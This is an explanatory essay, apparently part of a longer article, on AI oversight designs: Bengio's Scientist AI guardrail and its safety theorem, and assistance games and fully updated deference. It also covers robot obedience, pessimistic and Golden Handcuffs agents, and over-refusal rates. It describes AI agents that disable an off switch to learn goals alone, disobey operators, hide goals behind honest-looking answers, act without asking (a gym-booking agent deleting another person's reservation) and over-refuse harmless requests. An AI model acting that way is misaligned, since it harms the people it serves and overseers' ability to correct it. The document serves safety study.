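The guardrail would be in more serious trouble if the Predictor itself had a hidden goal and consistently underestimated the harm in actions that served it. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses this danger. Training involves chance, because the network starts with random weights and sees the data in random order, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors. The theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one:

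P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole period of use by more than a limit that designers set, compared with a system that withholds every answer.

The other two terms depend on the training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The proof groups Predictors with similar losses into bands. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase this fraction, in any band and at any step.

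For example, suppose that at some point in training there is a 0.3 chance that the Predictor is in a high-loss band and a 0.7 chance that it is in a low-loss band. Before training, one in a million Predictors in the high-loss band and two in a million in the low-loss band were dangerous, and C_bad is 100. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most

0.3 × 100 × 0.000001 + 0.7 × 100 × 0.000002 = 0.00017.

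The theorem uses the larger fraction for both bands, which gives a slightly looser limit of 100 × 0.000002 = 0.0002. The same reasoning works for any number of bands.

The theorem would be useless if C_bad were 500,000, because the limit would be 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once they assume that C_bad exists, and that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their arguments that both are small.

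### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users to permit severe harm on that scale. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

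This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. A network's mistakes are often related. For example, a Predictor that failed to learn that a certain phrase signals a crisis could make the same mistake in thousands of conversations. In the extreme case where one misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be one in 100.

The argument is also weaker for the reservoir, because a single underestimate could be enough to flood the town. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones. If the guardrail estimated the probability of harm at 0.04 when the posterior was 0.06, that would be a single error and not a very large one, but the guardrail would permit the release under a threshold of 0.05.

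For C_bad, they rely on a property called consequence invariance. The training procedure must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. Training can then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they happen to share some feature that lowers the loss. An appendix breaks this down further. Within one band of similar loss, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most

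exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous Predictors become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ measures how far the random starting weights favour those patterns, and K measures how much the features visible to the training procedure could reveal about which Predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to depend on the number of errors the harm requires, which they think is far smaller than d. But they warn that dΨ can collapse if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss, because many Predictors could then make them.

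Researchers could test parts of this argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses, or by checking whether features such as the size of the training updates predict which Predictors are dangerous. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

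### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem defines danger by the posterior, which may differ from the true probabilities. If heavy silt is missing from the list, the posterior flood risk of the release is 0.004. The release then does not make a Predictor that outputs exactly 0.004 count as dangerous, even though its guardrail lets the gates open and the town will probably flood. The same applies if heavy silt is on the list but has so small a prior that the average risk is 0.007. The theorem therefore does not protect against a missing theory or a badly chosen prior.

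The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and deliberate misuse by people. LawZero's announcement repeats these limits and adds that the argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, since a Predictor that matches the posterior cannot also distort its answers. But matching the posterior does not make an action safe if the posterior is wrong.

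Even a perfect copy of the posterior meets the theorem's definition of safety only if the answers that pass the guardrail together stay within the designers' overall limit on harm. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume this in each deployment.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result that does not need C_bad. If the Predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within the overall limit, then the trained system also stays within it, given unlimited computation. The result provides no assurance about a Predictor whose training stops earlier, as all real training does.

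### Could a predictor still acquire a goal?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training doesn't reward the Predictor for making the world more predictable, because it trains on a fixed dataset and nothing that happens after its release can improve its score. A reservoir system that predicted floods could be right more often if it encouraged the operator to keep the gates permanently shut, but by their account its training would not reward this. Later events can enter the dataset for a new Predictor, but only as further evidence to explain.

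This reply depends on developers following the rule strictly. If a company tested two versions of the Predictor with customers and kept the one with better results, it would be selecting the Predictor for its consequences, which the rule forbids. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to do this.

Training might also produce a network with a goal, even though no one rewarded it for having one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of underestimates. Such a pattern counts towards R_shell whatever its origin, and they argue that it is rare.

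Scientist AI's proponents concede more about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report everything its internal workings represent. A network might encode that silt has narrowed the channel but not use this in its answer about floods. Scientist AI partly addresses this by having the Explainer state possible causes, whose probabilities feed into the final answer. If an explanation sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion, the probabilities become inconsistent and training penalises the Predictor.

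Bengio argued in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The difference matters for a guardrail. Suppose the network contains enough information to give a flood a probability of 0.9. If it reports 0.3, the guardrail still refuses to let the gates open, but if it reports 0.01, the guardrail allows it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that some internal representations may be impossible to put into words. A network could in principle pursue a hidden goal while giving coherent explanations and distorting only the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this distortion would be a coordinated departure from the posterior, so the theorem covers it even without a full solution to the problem. That argument again relies on R_shell being small, which they say no one has yet formally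 established for any specific scenario.

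## What is left of each kind of safety once the system has learned a great deal?

Both designs rely on the system's uncertainty to make it cautious, and that uncertainty shrinks as the system learns. After some years at the dam, the system will have seen hundreds of the operator's decisions and thousands of gauge readings, and may be almost sure what residents want and how the river behaves. It needs less caution if those beliefs are correct, but nothing in them will make it stop if they are wrong.

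### Learning first, then acting alone

An agent that defers to people because it is unsure what they want may do better by finding out and then acting without them. This is the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised it as an objection to the work on assistance games at Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley.

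The blogger Scott Alexander explains the problem in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. That leaves red paperclips and yellow staples. If the AI picks one, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the value for certain. Shutdown is better than either if people would then achieve more than half the value by themselves. With a million possibilities instead of two, guessing would be almost worthless, so shutdown would be better even if people could achieve only a little by themselves.

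But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which product people want, and make it. If the AI is better than people at making things, doing so is worth more than letting them take over.

The same option can arise at the dam. Suppose the operator errs one time in ten, so waiting for a decision is worth 5.7. Suppose the system could instead disable the switch, spend a day reading residents' messages, and work out what they want with a 1 per cent chance of error. The formula for waiting, 7 − 13e, applies to any source of answers with error rate e, so this plan is worth 6.87. The system therefore gains 1.17 by shutting the operator out, even though it is only 70 per cent sure what residents want when it disables the switch. The off-switch theorem does not cover this case, because in the off-switch game the person's decision is the agent's only source of information.

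Once the system has learned, it also has less reason to ask. The next table shows what happens as evidence builds up that residents want the release, which is still worth 10 if they do and −20 if they don't:

| Probability that residents want the release | Evidence needed to get there from 0.7 | Δ with a perfect operator | Highest error rate the system tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 6 | 46% |
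| 0.9 | 3.9 to 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 42 to 1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 428 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

(Evidence of 42 to 1 means observations that are 42 times as likely if residents want the release as if they don't.)

### Is it a failure if the agent is right?

In an exchange that Alexander published with his explanation, Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself a plan. The agent would announce it and let a person object, unless observing was certain to be harmless, and Russell saw no problem in that case. This follows from the theorem if the person never errs, but the operator at the dam sometimes does. If the operator wrongly forbade the day's reading one time in ten, asking permission would lower the reading's value from 6.87 to about 6.2, so the system would not ask.

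Russell also argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out every other goal. If the prior left out people's true goal but included one that would give them 99.9 per cent of the value, he thought they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

If we measure an error in the goal by its results, as in that last reply, a small omission can be a large error. Suppose the system has learned everything residents care about except one village's water intake, which large releases clog with mud. It will choose the largest release whenever that brings even a slight gain elsewhere, and the village will lose its water each time.

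A more general defence of assistance games is that an agent will resist shutdown only when resisting serves people better, provided its prior includes people's true goal and it reasons well from the evidence. On this view, any harm must come from a goal missing from the prior or from mistaken beliefs, so fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Mistaken beliefs remain a serious risk, since developers may select systems more for getting things done than for being right.

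The trouble with this defence is that people want an off switch for exactly those two cases. Designers with a method that was sure to learn the right goal would not need the agent to defer. If their method has a flaw, the agent's uncertainty protects them only until the agent has finished learning. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the exchange, arguing that people would never need to stop an AI built with a perfect learning rule, but that an AI whose rule was missing one line of code would not let anyone add it.

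He adds that an agent can stop learning before it is certain, once it expects to gain less from further evidence than it would lose by gathering it. It can also foresee that point, and so has a reason to protect itself from shutdown beforehand. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule people can now state to produce a result so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

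Uncertainty may still be useful for a while. An agent that has much to learn has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and designers could use that time to improve how it learns. How long the agent's uncertainty stays useful depends partly on how often people make mistakes.

### An order obeyed at first and ignored later

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person in every round and chooses whether to follow it. The person knows how much each feature of an action matters, but the robot has to infer this from the orders, some of which may be poor.

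Provably, the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person never errs. If every order so far was the best one available, then any preferences that fit all the orders also make the latest order best, and so does their average. Learning alone therefore does not lead the robot to disobey such a person.

When the person giving orders sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell over time while its advantage over the one that always obeyed grew. The advantage eventually became largest with the most error-prone people, though it took longer to build up because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

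In the dam example, suppose the operator errs one time in ten and residents want the same thing before every storm. If the operator refuses the first release the system proposes, the probability that residents want it drops from 0.7 to about 0.21. Opening the gates would then be worth −13.8 on average, so the system obeys. If the operator instead approves releases before two storms and refuses before the third, the approvals raise the probability to 0.995 and the refusal lowers it only to 0.955. Opening the gates is still worth 8.6 on average, so the system treats the refusal as a mistake and opens them.

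It would have stopped waiting for the operator's decision after the first approval, which raises the probability to 0.955. At that probability, the system tolerates an error rate of only about 9 per cent.

The result is different if residents can change their minds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this between one storm and the next. The system is then never more than 90 per cent sure before a new storm, however many approvals it has seen. At that level it tolerates an error rate of up to 18 per cent, so it keeps waiting for this operator. An agent can keep deferring if each new case raises a doubt that the person's decision would help to settle.

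Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list of features. A robot that considered irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still came to outperform blind obedience. When some features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. The system that overlooks the village's water intake has the same problem: it can't explain an order to keep the release small, so it is likely to treat the order as a human error. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

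"Should Robots be Obedient?" recommends a robot that ignores its prior and acts on the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. This robot obeys the first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences would. It also makes the same choices if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. In the paper's model of human error, doubling both the strength of someone's preferences and the amount of noise leaves every prediction unchanged. A mistake about the noise therefore changes how strong the estimated preferences are, but not which action looks best. The same mistake can change the choices of the robot that would be best with a perfect model, because its prior already favours preferences of a certain strength.

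This estimate can also be used to detect missing features, because a robot that uses it with the right features should obey almost any first order. In the simulations, one robot checked for this during a ten-order trial period, which Carey later criticised. It did better than a robot without a trial when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

### What evidence does to a harm bound

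New evidence can weaken refusal too. With α = 0.04, the heavy-silt theory's posterior of 0.05 was enough to keep the gates closed. If new gauge readings are 100 times as likely under either of the other theories as under heavy silt, the posterior of heavy silt falls to about 0.0005, the theory leaves the plausible set, and the harm bound drops from 0.60 to 0.02. The guardrail then allows the release.

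The 2026 rule, which uses the average, also becomes less strict. The average flood risk falls to about 0.004, almost as low as if heavy silt were not on the list, so the rule allows the release even with a threshold of 3.

The guardrail should relax in this way if the channel really is clear, and such misleading readings are unlikely if it is heavily silted. By the share-price argument, a true theory on the system's list has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting probability, and any point can be taken as the start. So if the heavy-silt theory is true, its posterior, now 0.05, has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.0005.

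The guardrail may drop the theory long before that, however, because the theory leaves the plausible set as soon as its posterior is below α:

| α | Evidence that removes heavy silt from the set | Chance that it ever drops out if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.3 to 1 | at most 80% |
| 0.004 | 13 to 1 | at most 8% |
| 0.0005 | 105 to 1 | at most 1% |

With α = 0.04, a single mildly reassuring reading could be enough to open the gates, whereas with α = 0.0005 the guardrail would still refuse, because even evidence of 100 to 1 would be just short of enough. A small α makes caution last longer and protects a true theory from being dropped because of unlucky readings. If the theory is false and predicts the readings badly, further evidence will still remove it.

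The method of keeping a plausible set comes from work on imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to act as a person would and asks that person when it is unsure. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to that action, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a two-thirds chance that a travel agent would book a restaurant with a Michelin star, and another gives one third. The system books a starred restaurant with probability 1/3, books an unstarred one with probability 1/3, and asks the travel agent with probability 1/3. If new evidence rules out one of the models, the system stops asking.

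Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the agent. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever left, and the system asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and the system asked for help on about 4 per cent of those steps. They also prove that such requests become rare in general, while events that would have been unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely.

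They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, which designers have to estimate. In the travel agency, they set it at 10⁻¹⁴, about 190 million times smaller than the prior each model would have if all were equally likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a similar imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. It notes that the agent may keep needing human oversight, which could be a significant drawback.

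### The same protection for beliefs about people

The share-price argument holds whatever the hypotheses are about, so it also applies to an assistance game, as long as the true preferences are on the agent's list and its model of human behaviour is right. Suppose residents do want to keep the water, and the system initially gives this a probability of 0.3. The chance that this probability ever falls below 0.003 is at most 1 per cent. The chance that it ever falls to 0.01, where the system tolerates an operator error rate of only 2 per cent, is at most 1 in 30.

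The weak point is the system's model of how the operator behaves, because the bound no longer applies if that model is wrong. Suppose the system believes that the operator makes the right decision nine times in ten, but the operator actually approves nine releases in ten out of habit, whatever residents want. Two approvals in a row would make the system 99.5 per cent sure that residents want the release. If residents wanted to keep the water, two approvals in a row would happen 1 per cent of the time under the system's model, but 81 per cent of the time with the habitual operator. A harm bound fails in a similar way when the true theory of the river is missing from the list.

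So doubt need not fade faster in one design than in the other, but the designs use it differently. In an assistance game, the incentive to defer shrinks gradually as the probability of a mistake falls. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory gives a theory full weight while its posterior probability is above the cut-off, and none once it falls below.

The guardrail can also refuse when it has no doubt about the channel's condition, because it compares risk with a threshold. If further readings established that the channel was full of silt, the flood risk would be 0.60, and the guardrail would refuse the release every time. A deferring system that became certain of what residents wanted would no longer gain anything by waiting for the operator, so it would be safe only if it had learned the right goal.

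### Doubts that no data can remove

Some doubts remain however much a system learns. The cautious agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) inspired the imitation method. The paper proves that if the true theory has a prior above zero, the posterior of each theory almost certainly settles at some value, which need not be 0 or 1. If two theories predict exactly the same observations, as the two readings of "flood" do while the town's sensor works, their relative probabilities never change.

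Beliefs about what people want have a similar problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an agent can already predict everything a person would do. To learn what the person wants, it must still separate their goals from how they pursue them. It cannot do this from behaviour alone, because any goal fits any behaviour if the person pursues the goal badly enough.

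Suppose the operator approves every release before a storm. The operator may want the releases and choose well, want the opposite and always choose the worse option, or want nothing in particular and approve out of habit. All three explanations fit every approval, so a thousand more approvals would not help to distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve such ties here. If one measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, "this person does what they do out of habit" is simpler than a realistic account of someone's goals and biases. An account in which the goals are reversed and the person always fails is about as simple as the realistic one. A system relying on simplicity alone would give these two accounts similar weight, and their values for any release would nearly cancel out. Designers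 therefore have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observing behaviour can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

A doubt of this kind gives an agent no reason to defer. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.90 to the operator wanting the release (worth 10), 0.05 to the reverse (worth −10) and 0.05 to habit (worth 0). Opening the gates is worth 8.5 on average. The operator would approve in all three cases, so waiting is also worth 8.5 and Δ is 0. The system acts as if it were certain of the average, as any agent does when it cannot learn more about its goal. A doubt can sustain deference only if the person's next decision can help settle it and earlier evidence has not already settled it.

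Sometimes a doubt looks permanent only because the agent has a poor model of how people communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calculates a ceiling on what a robot can learn from one move if it assumes that the person acts as if alone. Suppose the move is one of k best moves for the person's real goal and one of m best moves for another goal. If the real goal has prior b, then even a perfectly rational person cannot raise its probability above

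m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

In the block-building game, m is 2 and k is 1. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape. If m and k are equal, the robot learns nothing from the move. The ceiling disappears if the person chooses moves partly to inform the robot and the robot expects this.

For Scientist AI, lasting uncertainty about values is uncertainty about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the system, like human scientists, has no guarantee of converging on moral truth. If it gives a 30 per cent probability to the interpretation that water in the streets counts as a flood, gauge readings will not change that figure. But the guardrail can act without settling the question. Under the 2026 rule, it keeps giving that interpretation a weight of 30 per cent, while under the 2025 rule, it refuses for as long as the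 interpretation remains plausible and puts the risk above the limit.

The same can happen with a physical theory about something nobody has tried. Suppose the largest release so far was 500 cubic metres of water per second, and the system now considers one of 800. The town's levee would certainly hold under one theory and would have a 0.8 chance of failing under another. If the theories start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, fifty years of smaller releases won't change those probabilities, because the levee holds for smaller releases under both theories.

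With α = 0.04, both theories stay in the plausible set, so the harm bound is 0.8 and the guardrail refuses the larger release each time. An agent in an assistance game would average over the two theories and get a risk of 0.08. If the release was worth 10 when the levee held and −50 when it failed, opening the gates would be worth 5.2 on average. The operator knows no more about the levee than the agent does, so the agent would open the gates without asking.

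## What do deference and refusal cost, and what happens after each?

A guardrail that always blocks the release of 800 cubic metres per second protects the town if the levee is weak, but if the levee is sound, it prevents a useful release every time the reservoir fills. A deferring system instead takes up the operator's time, and designers who try to make it defer more can make it worse at its job.

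### Doubt beyond the evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what is lost when a designer strengthens an agent's deference by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. In their model, the designer programs a robot for a customer it has never met. The robot is given the distribution of customers' preferences and a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule gives, so the added doubt makes it less useful.

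Suppose the evidence at the dam supports a probability of 0.99 that residents want the release, and the operator errs one time in ten. Opening the gates at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 8.89. If designers make the system assign a probability of 0.7 instead, it waits, and the residents lose about 0.8. They lose more from the opposite mistake: a system that assigns 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.7 opens the gates at once, and the residents lose 4.7.

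The price rises when the agent has more options, because the same doubt also makes it worse at choosing what to propose. Suppose the system can propose one release schedule before the storm. Only one schedule suits the residents. It is worth 10, and any other is worth −2. A message from the town names the right schedule 80 per cent of the time, and the operator approves only the right one. To strengthen deference, designers make the system treat the message as pure noise, so that it picks a schedule at random:

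| Schedules to choose from | Use of the message | Incentive to wait, Δ | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Believes it | 0.4 | 8 |
| 2 | Ignores it | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | Believes it | 0.4 | 8 |
| 10 | Ignores it | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the incentive rises from 0.4 to 1. As a result, the residents lose 3 with two schedules and 7 with ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations and concluded that oversight is likely to be harder to secure as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

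### The operator's time

The off-switch game leaves out the time and attention a person spends answering. If the time and attention the operator spends on each question are worth 0.5, the system should ask only when Δ is larger than 0.5. With a perfect operator, Δ is 2 when the system is 90 per cent sure that residents want the release, and 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure. The system would ask in the first case and go ahead with the release in the second.

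Questions also compete for the operator's attention. An operator who gets five a day might err 5 per cent of the time, which makes waiting worth 6.35 in the original reservoir example. If the same operator gets two hundred a day and errs 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 1.8, not much more than the 1 from opening the gates without asking. A trivial question can therefore do harm by making the operator less careful about an important one. The off-switch game leaves out this effect because it has only one decision.

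### False alarms that no data can refute

A guardrail can refuse without taking up anyone's time, but it can refuse far too often. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues warned of false alarms caused by simple theories that no amount of data rules out, and such theories are easy to construct.

Suppose the operator wants to open a small side gate to flush a fish ladder. Nobody has opened the gate before, but opening it is harmless. One theory matches the clear-channel theory except that opening the side gate makes the dam collapse. As with the two theories of the levee, ordinary operation cannot change their relative probability. If the odd exception makes the collapse theory's prior a thousandth of the clear-channel theory's, its posterior will stay a thousandth as large.

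The plausible set excludes this theory at α = 0.04 but includes it at α = 0.0005, where the harm bound is 1 and the guardrail refuses. The guardrail will keep refusing, because only opening the gate could refute the theory. Somebody could write a similar theory about any untried action. A low α keeps both unlikely true theories and false alarms in the set, since the guardrail cannot distinguish them. This may help explain why the agent in the slot-machine experiment earned so little when α was low.

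A guardrail that averages over theories raises fewer false alarms, but it still raises some. The collapse theory adds only 0.001 to the average risk, far below a limit of 0.05. But the 2026 rule measures the rise in log-odds, which makes it stricter when the chance of a flood is lower. On a calm day, when that chance is one in a million, adding 0.001 raises the log-odds by 6.9, and a guardrail with a threshold of 4 refuses. On a stormy day, when the chance is already 0.001, the same addition raises them by about 0.7, and the gate can open.

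The separate limit on total risk can also cause needless refusals. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing that limit among the answers a system releases. If a thousand answers equally share a total rise of 3 in log-odds, and the rises add up, each answer is allowed to raise the odds of harm by only 0.3 per cent.

### When keeping the gates shut floods the town

So far, the valley has only missed a benefit when the system refused. Suppose instead that the storm could overwhelm the dam. If the gates stay closed, there is a 0.10 chance that the dam fails and floods the town. If they open, the average risk of a flood is 0.034, as before, but the risk under the heavy-silt theory is 0.60. A guardrail that applies a limit of 0.05 to the worst plausible theory blocks the release. By the system's own average estimate, the town is then nearly three times as likely to flood as it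 would be with the gates open. The risk of keeping the gates closed also exceeds the limit, but the guardrail checks only proposed actions.

The 2026 rule avoids this by measuring risk relative to abstention. Opening the gates lowers the log-odds of a flood from −2.20 to −3.35. The rule counts this decrease as zero, so it allows the release.

The quality of the comparison depends on how designers define harm. If they count only flooding caused by a release, they leave out the failure of a full dam. The guardrail's risk estimate then rises from almost nothing to 0.034, and with a strict enough threshold the guardrail keeps the gates closed.

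A dangerous action can also look acceptable when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the dam has a 0.5 chance of failing if the gates stay closed, a full release has a 0.6 chance of flooding the town, and a half release has a 0.05 chance. If an agent proposes the full release, the log-odds of harm rise by only 0.4 and the guardrail allows it. The rule compares a proposal only with doing nothing, not with better proposals such as the half release. The paper's overall safety standard has the same weakness, because it compares the system with one that withholds every answer. A system can meet that standard and still be very dangerous if constant refusal would probably destroy the town.

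Bengio and colleagues write that when withholding isn't the conservative option, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guardrail on actions needs a conservative default to use if the proposed action looks riskier.

The off-switch game already includes a similar comparison, because U is the plan's value relative to shutdown. If closed gates might destroy the dam, a release that residents would otherwise dislike can have a positive U, and a rational operator would approve it. But the gates stay closed while the system waits for an answer, and the game assumes that one always comes. A real deferring system would also need instructions for what to do if a storm arrives while the operator is asleep.

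### What follows a stop

When an operator rejects a proposal, a deferring system learns something about what residents want and can make a better one. How much it learns depends on how the operator can reply. If one of ten equally likely schedules is right and an operator who makes no mistakes can only approve or refuse, the system needs 5.5 proposals on average to find it. If the operator can name the right schedule, one answer is enough. In both cases, the answer is useful only if it comes before the system acts.

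Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case reported by ABC News in which an Australian man was fourth in line for a place in a full gym class and asked an AI agent if it could improve his position. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It could have asked the man a question before acting, which would have taken him a few seconds to answer, but it tested the flaw by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man told it at once to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation.

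A guardrail's refusal adds no information about the river, because the guardrail calculated the risk from the system's existing beliefs. Something else has to decide what happens next. Lu and Bengio describe a layer of software around the agent that can add controls to an action, request a revised plan, pass the decision to a person, or start a safe fallback. At the dam, this might mean opening the gates with an observer posted downstream, proposing a smaller release, calling an engineer, or following a fixed schedule from the dam's manual.

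Each option has a weakness. Letting the agent revise its plan gives it another chance to find a plan that the guardrail misjudges. Calling the engineer helps only if the engineer knows more than the system or can inspect the channel, and the fixed schedule helps only if its authors foresaw a storm like this one.

### Handing control to a mentor

One kind of fallback is a mentor, a trusted person or policy that takes over when the system is unsure. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might also limit overcaution. For example, if the operator opened the side gate once and the dam stood, that would rule out the theory that opening the gate makes the dam collapse.

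Their suggestion draws on the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. This agent seeks reward, but it judges its options pessimistically across the world models it finds plausible, and it sometimes lets a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that, with enough pessimism, it almost certainly never causes an unprecedented event of a chosen class. At the dam, it would not be the first to release 800 cubic metres per second.

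This agent avoids unprecedented disasters because they are unprecedented, so nobody has to define harm for it. For the same reason, it also avoids unprecedented successes. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version, since the calculation is feasible only when the agent considers a very simple class of models.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar result with a simpler design. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, a large negative value that designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it stays in familiar conditions. In an unfamiliar situation, it cannot rule out −L and has too little to gain to justify the risk.

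The value of a situation is the agent's expected average reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever. Otherwise the average can't exceed 1, so

value ≤ (1 − p) · 1 − p · L = 1 − (L + 1)p.

If the value of its best policy falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor for that step. This must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough. A larger L makes the agent defer at a smaller suspicion of disaster.

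Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from what they do. If the agent is in control at step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3), for a stretch whose length grows with the logarithm of t. The share of steps these takeovers occupy eventually shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that they would be a great deal of work if the mentors were people. If each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the paper's formulas imply that mentors would still be in control for about a fifth of the time after a million steps, and about 3 per cent after a billion.

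In their first theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of its best mentor, is of order T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, for any small positive ε. The share of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than the best mentor therefore approaches zero as T grows.

The theorem does not guarantee that this happens soon. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). No agent's sum can exceed T, because the values being compared lie between 0 and 1. With L = 999, that term alone exceeds T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so any agent would satisfy the bound until then. The agent may learn much faster than the proof shows, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested it experimentally.

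The safety result rests on a measure of novelty: the length of the shortest program that could watch everything so far and stop at exactly this moment. "The first release above 500 cubic metres per second" is easy to program, so the moment just after such a release counts as very novel. The agent's prior gives weight to every computable world, including ones where rewards collapse at that moment, and shorter descriptions get more weight. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. The paper's Corollary 6 shows that if

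L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a fixed constant, the agent never takes an action that triggers E until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, which roughly quadruples the term in the regret limit.

This protection depends on the mentors, because once a mentor floods the town, a flood is no longer unprecedented. One precedent may not be enough for the agent's own policy to be able to cause a flood, since a larger L requires more of them. If L is 100 times the minimum in the corollary, the agent's own policy cannot cause the event until it has happened at least nine times. Mentors don't have to recognise every catastrophic action, but they do have to know a safe one. They may also take over after the agent has already made the situation difficult. An operator who gets control when the reservoir is full may have no safe action left.

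A record water level is also a simple, unprecedented event, so with a large enough L the agent would hand control to the operator when it occurs. The operator would then have to run the dam during the worst storm in its history.

Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. Nobody can compute the agent exactly. It cannot achieve a new result that needs more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

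### How often deployed models refuse harmless requests

Scientist AI is still under development, so measurements of overcaution come from other systems. Today's language models refuse because of their training or companies' filters, not because they have calculated a Bayesian bound on harm. Their refusals are evidence of what users lose through overcaution, but weak evidence of how cautious a Bayesian guardrail would be.

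Refusal rates on harmless prompts depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examines six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They refused at most 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, an older set built around safe requests that sound unsafe. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent.

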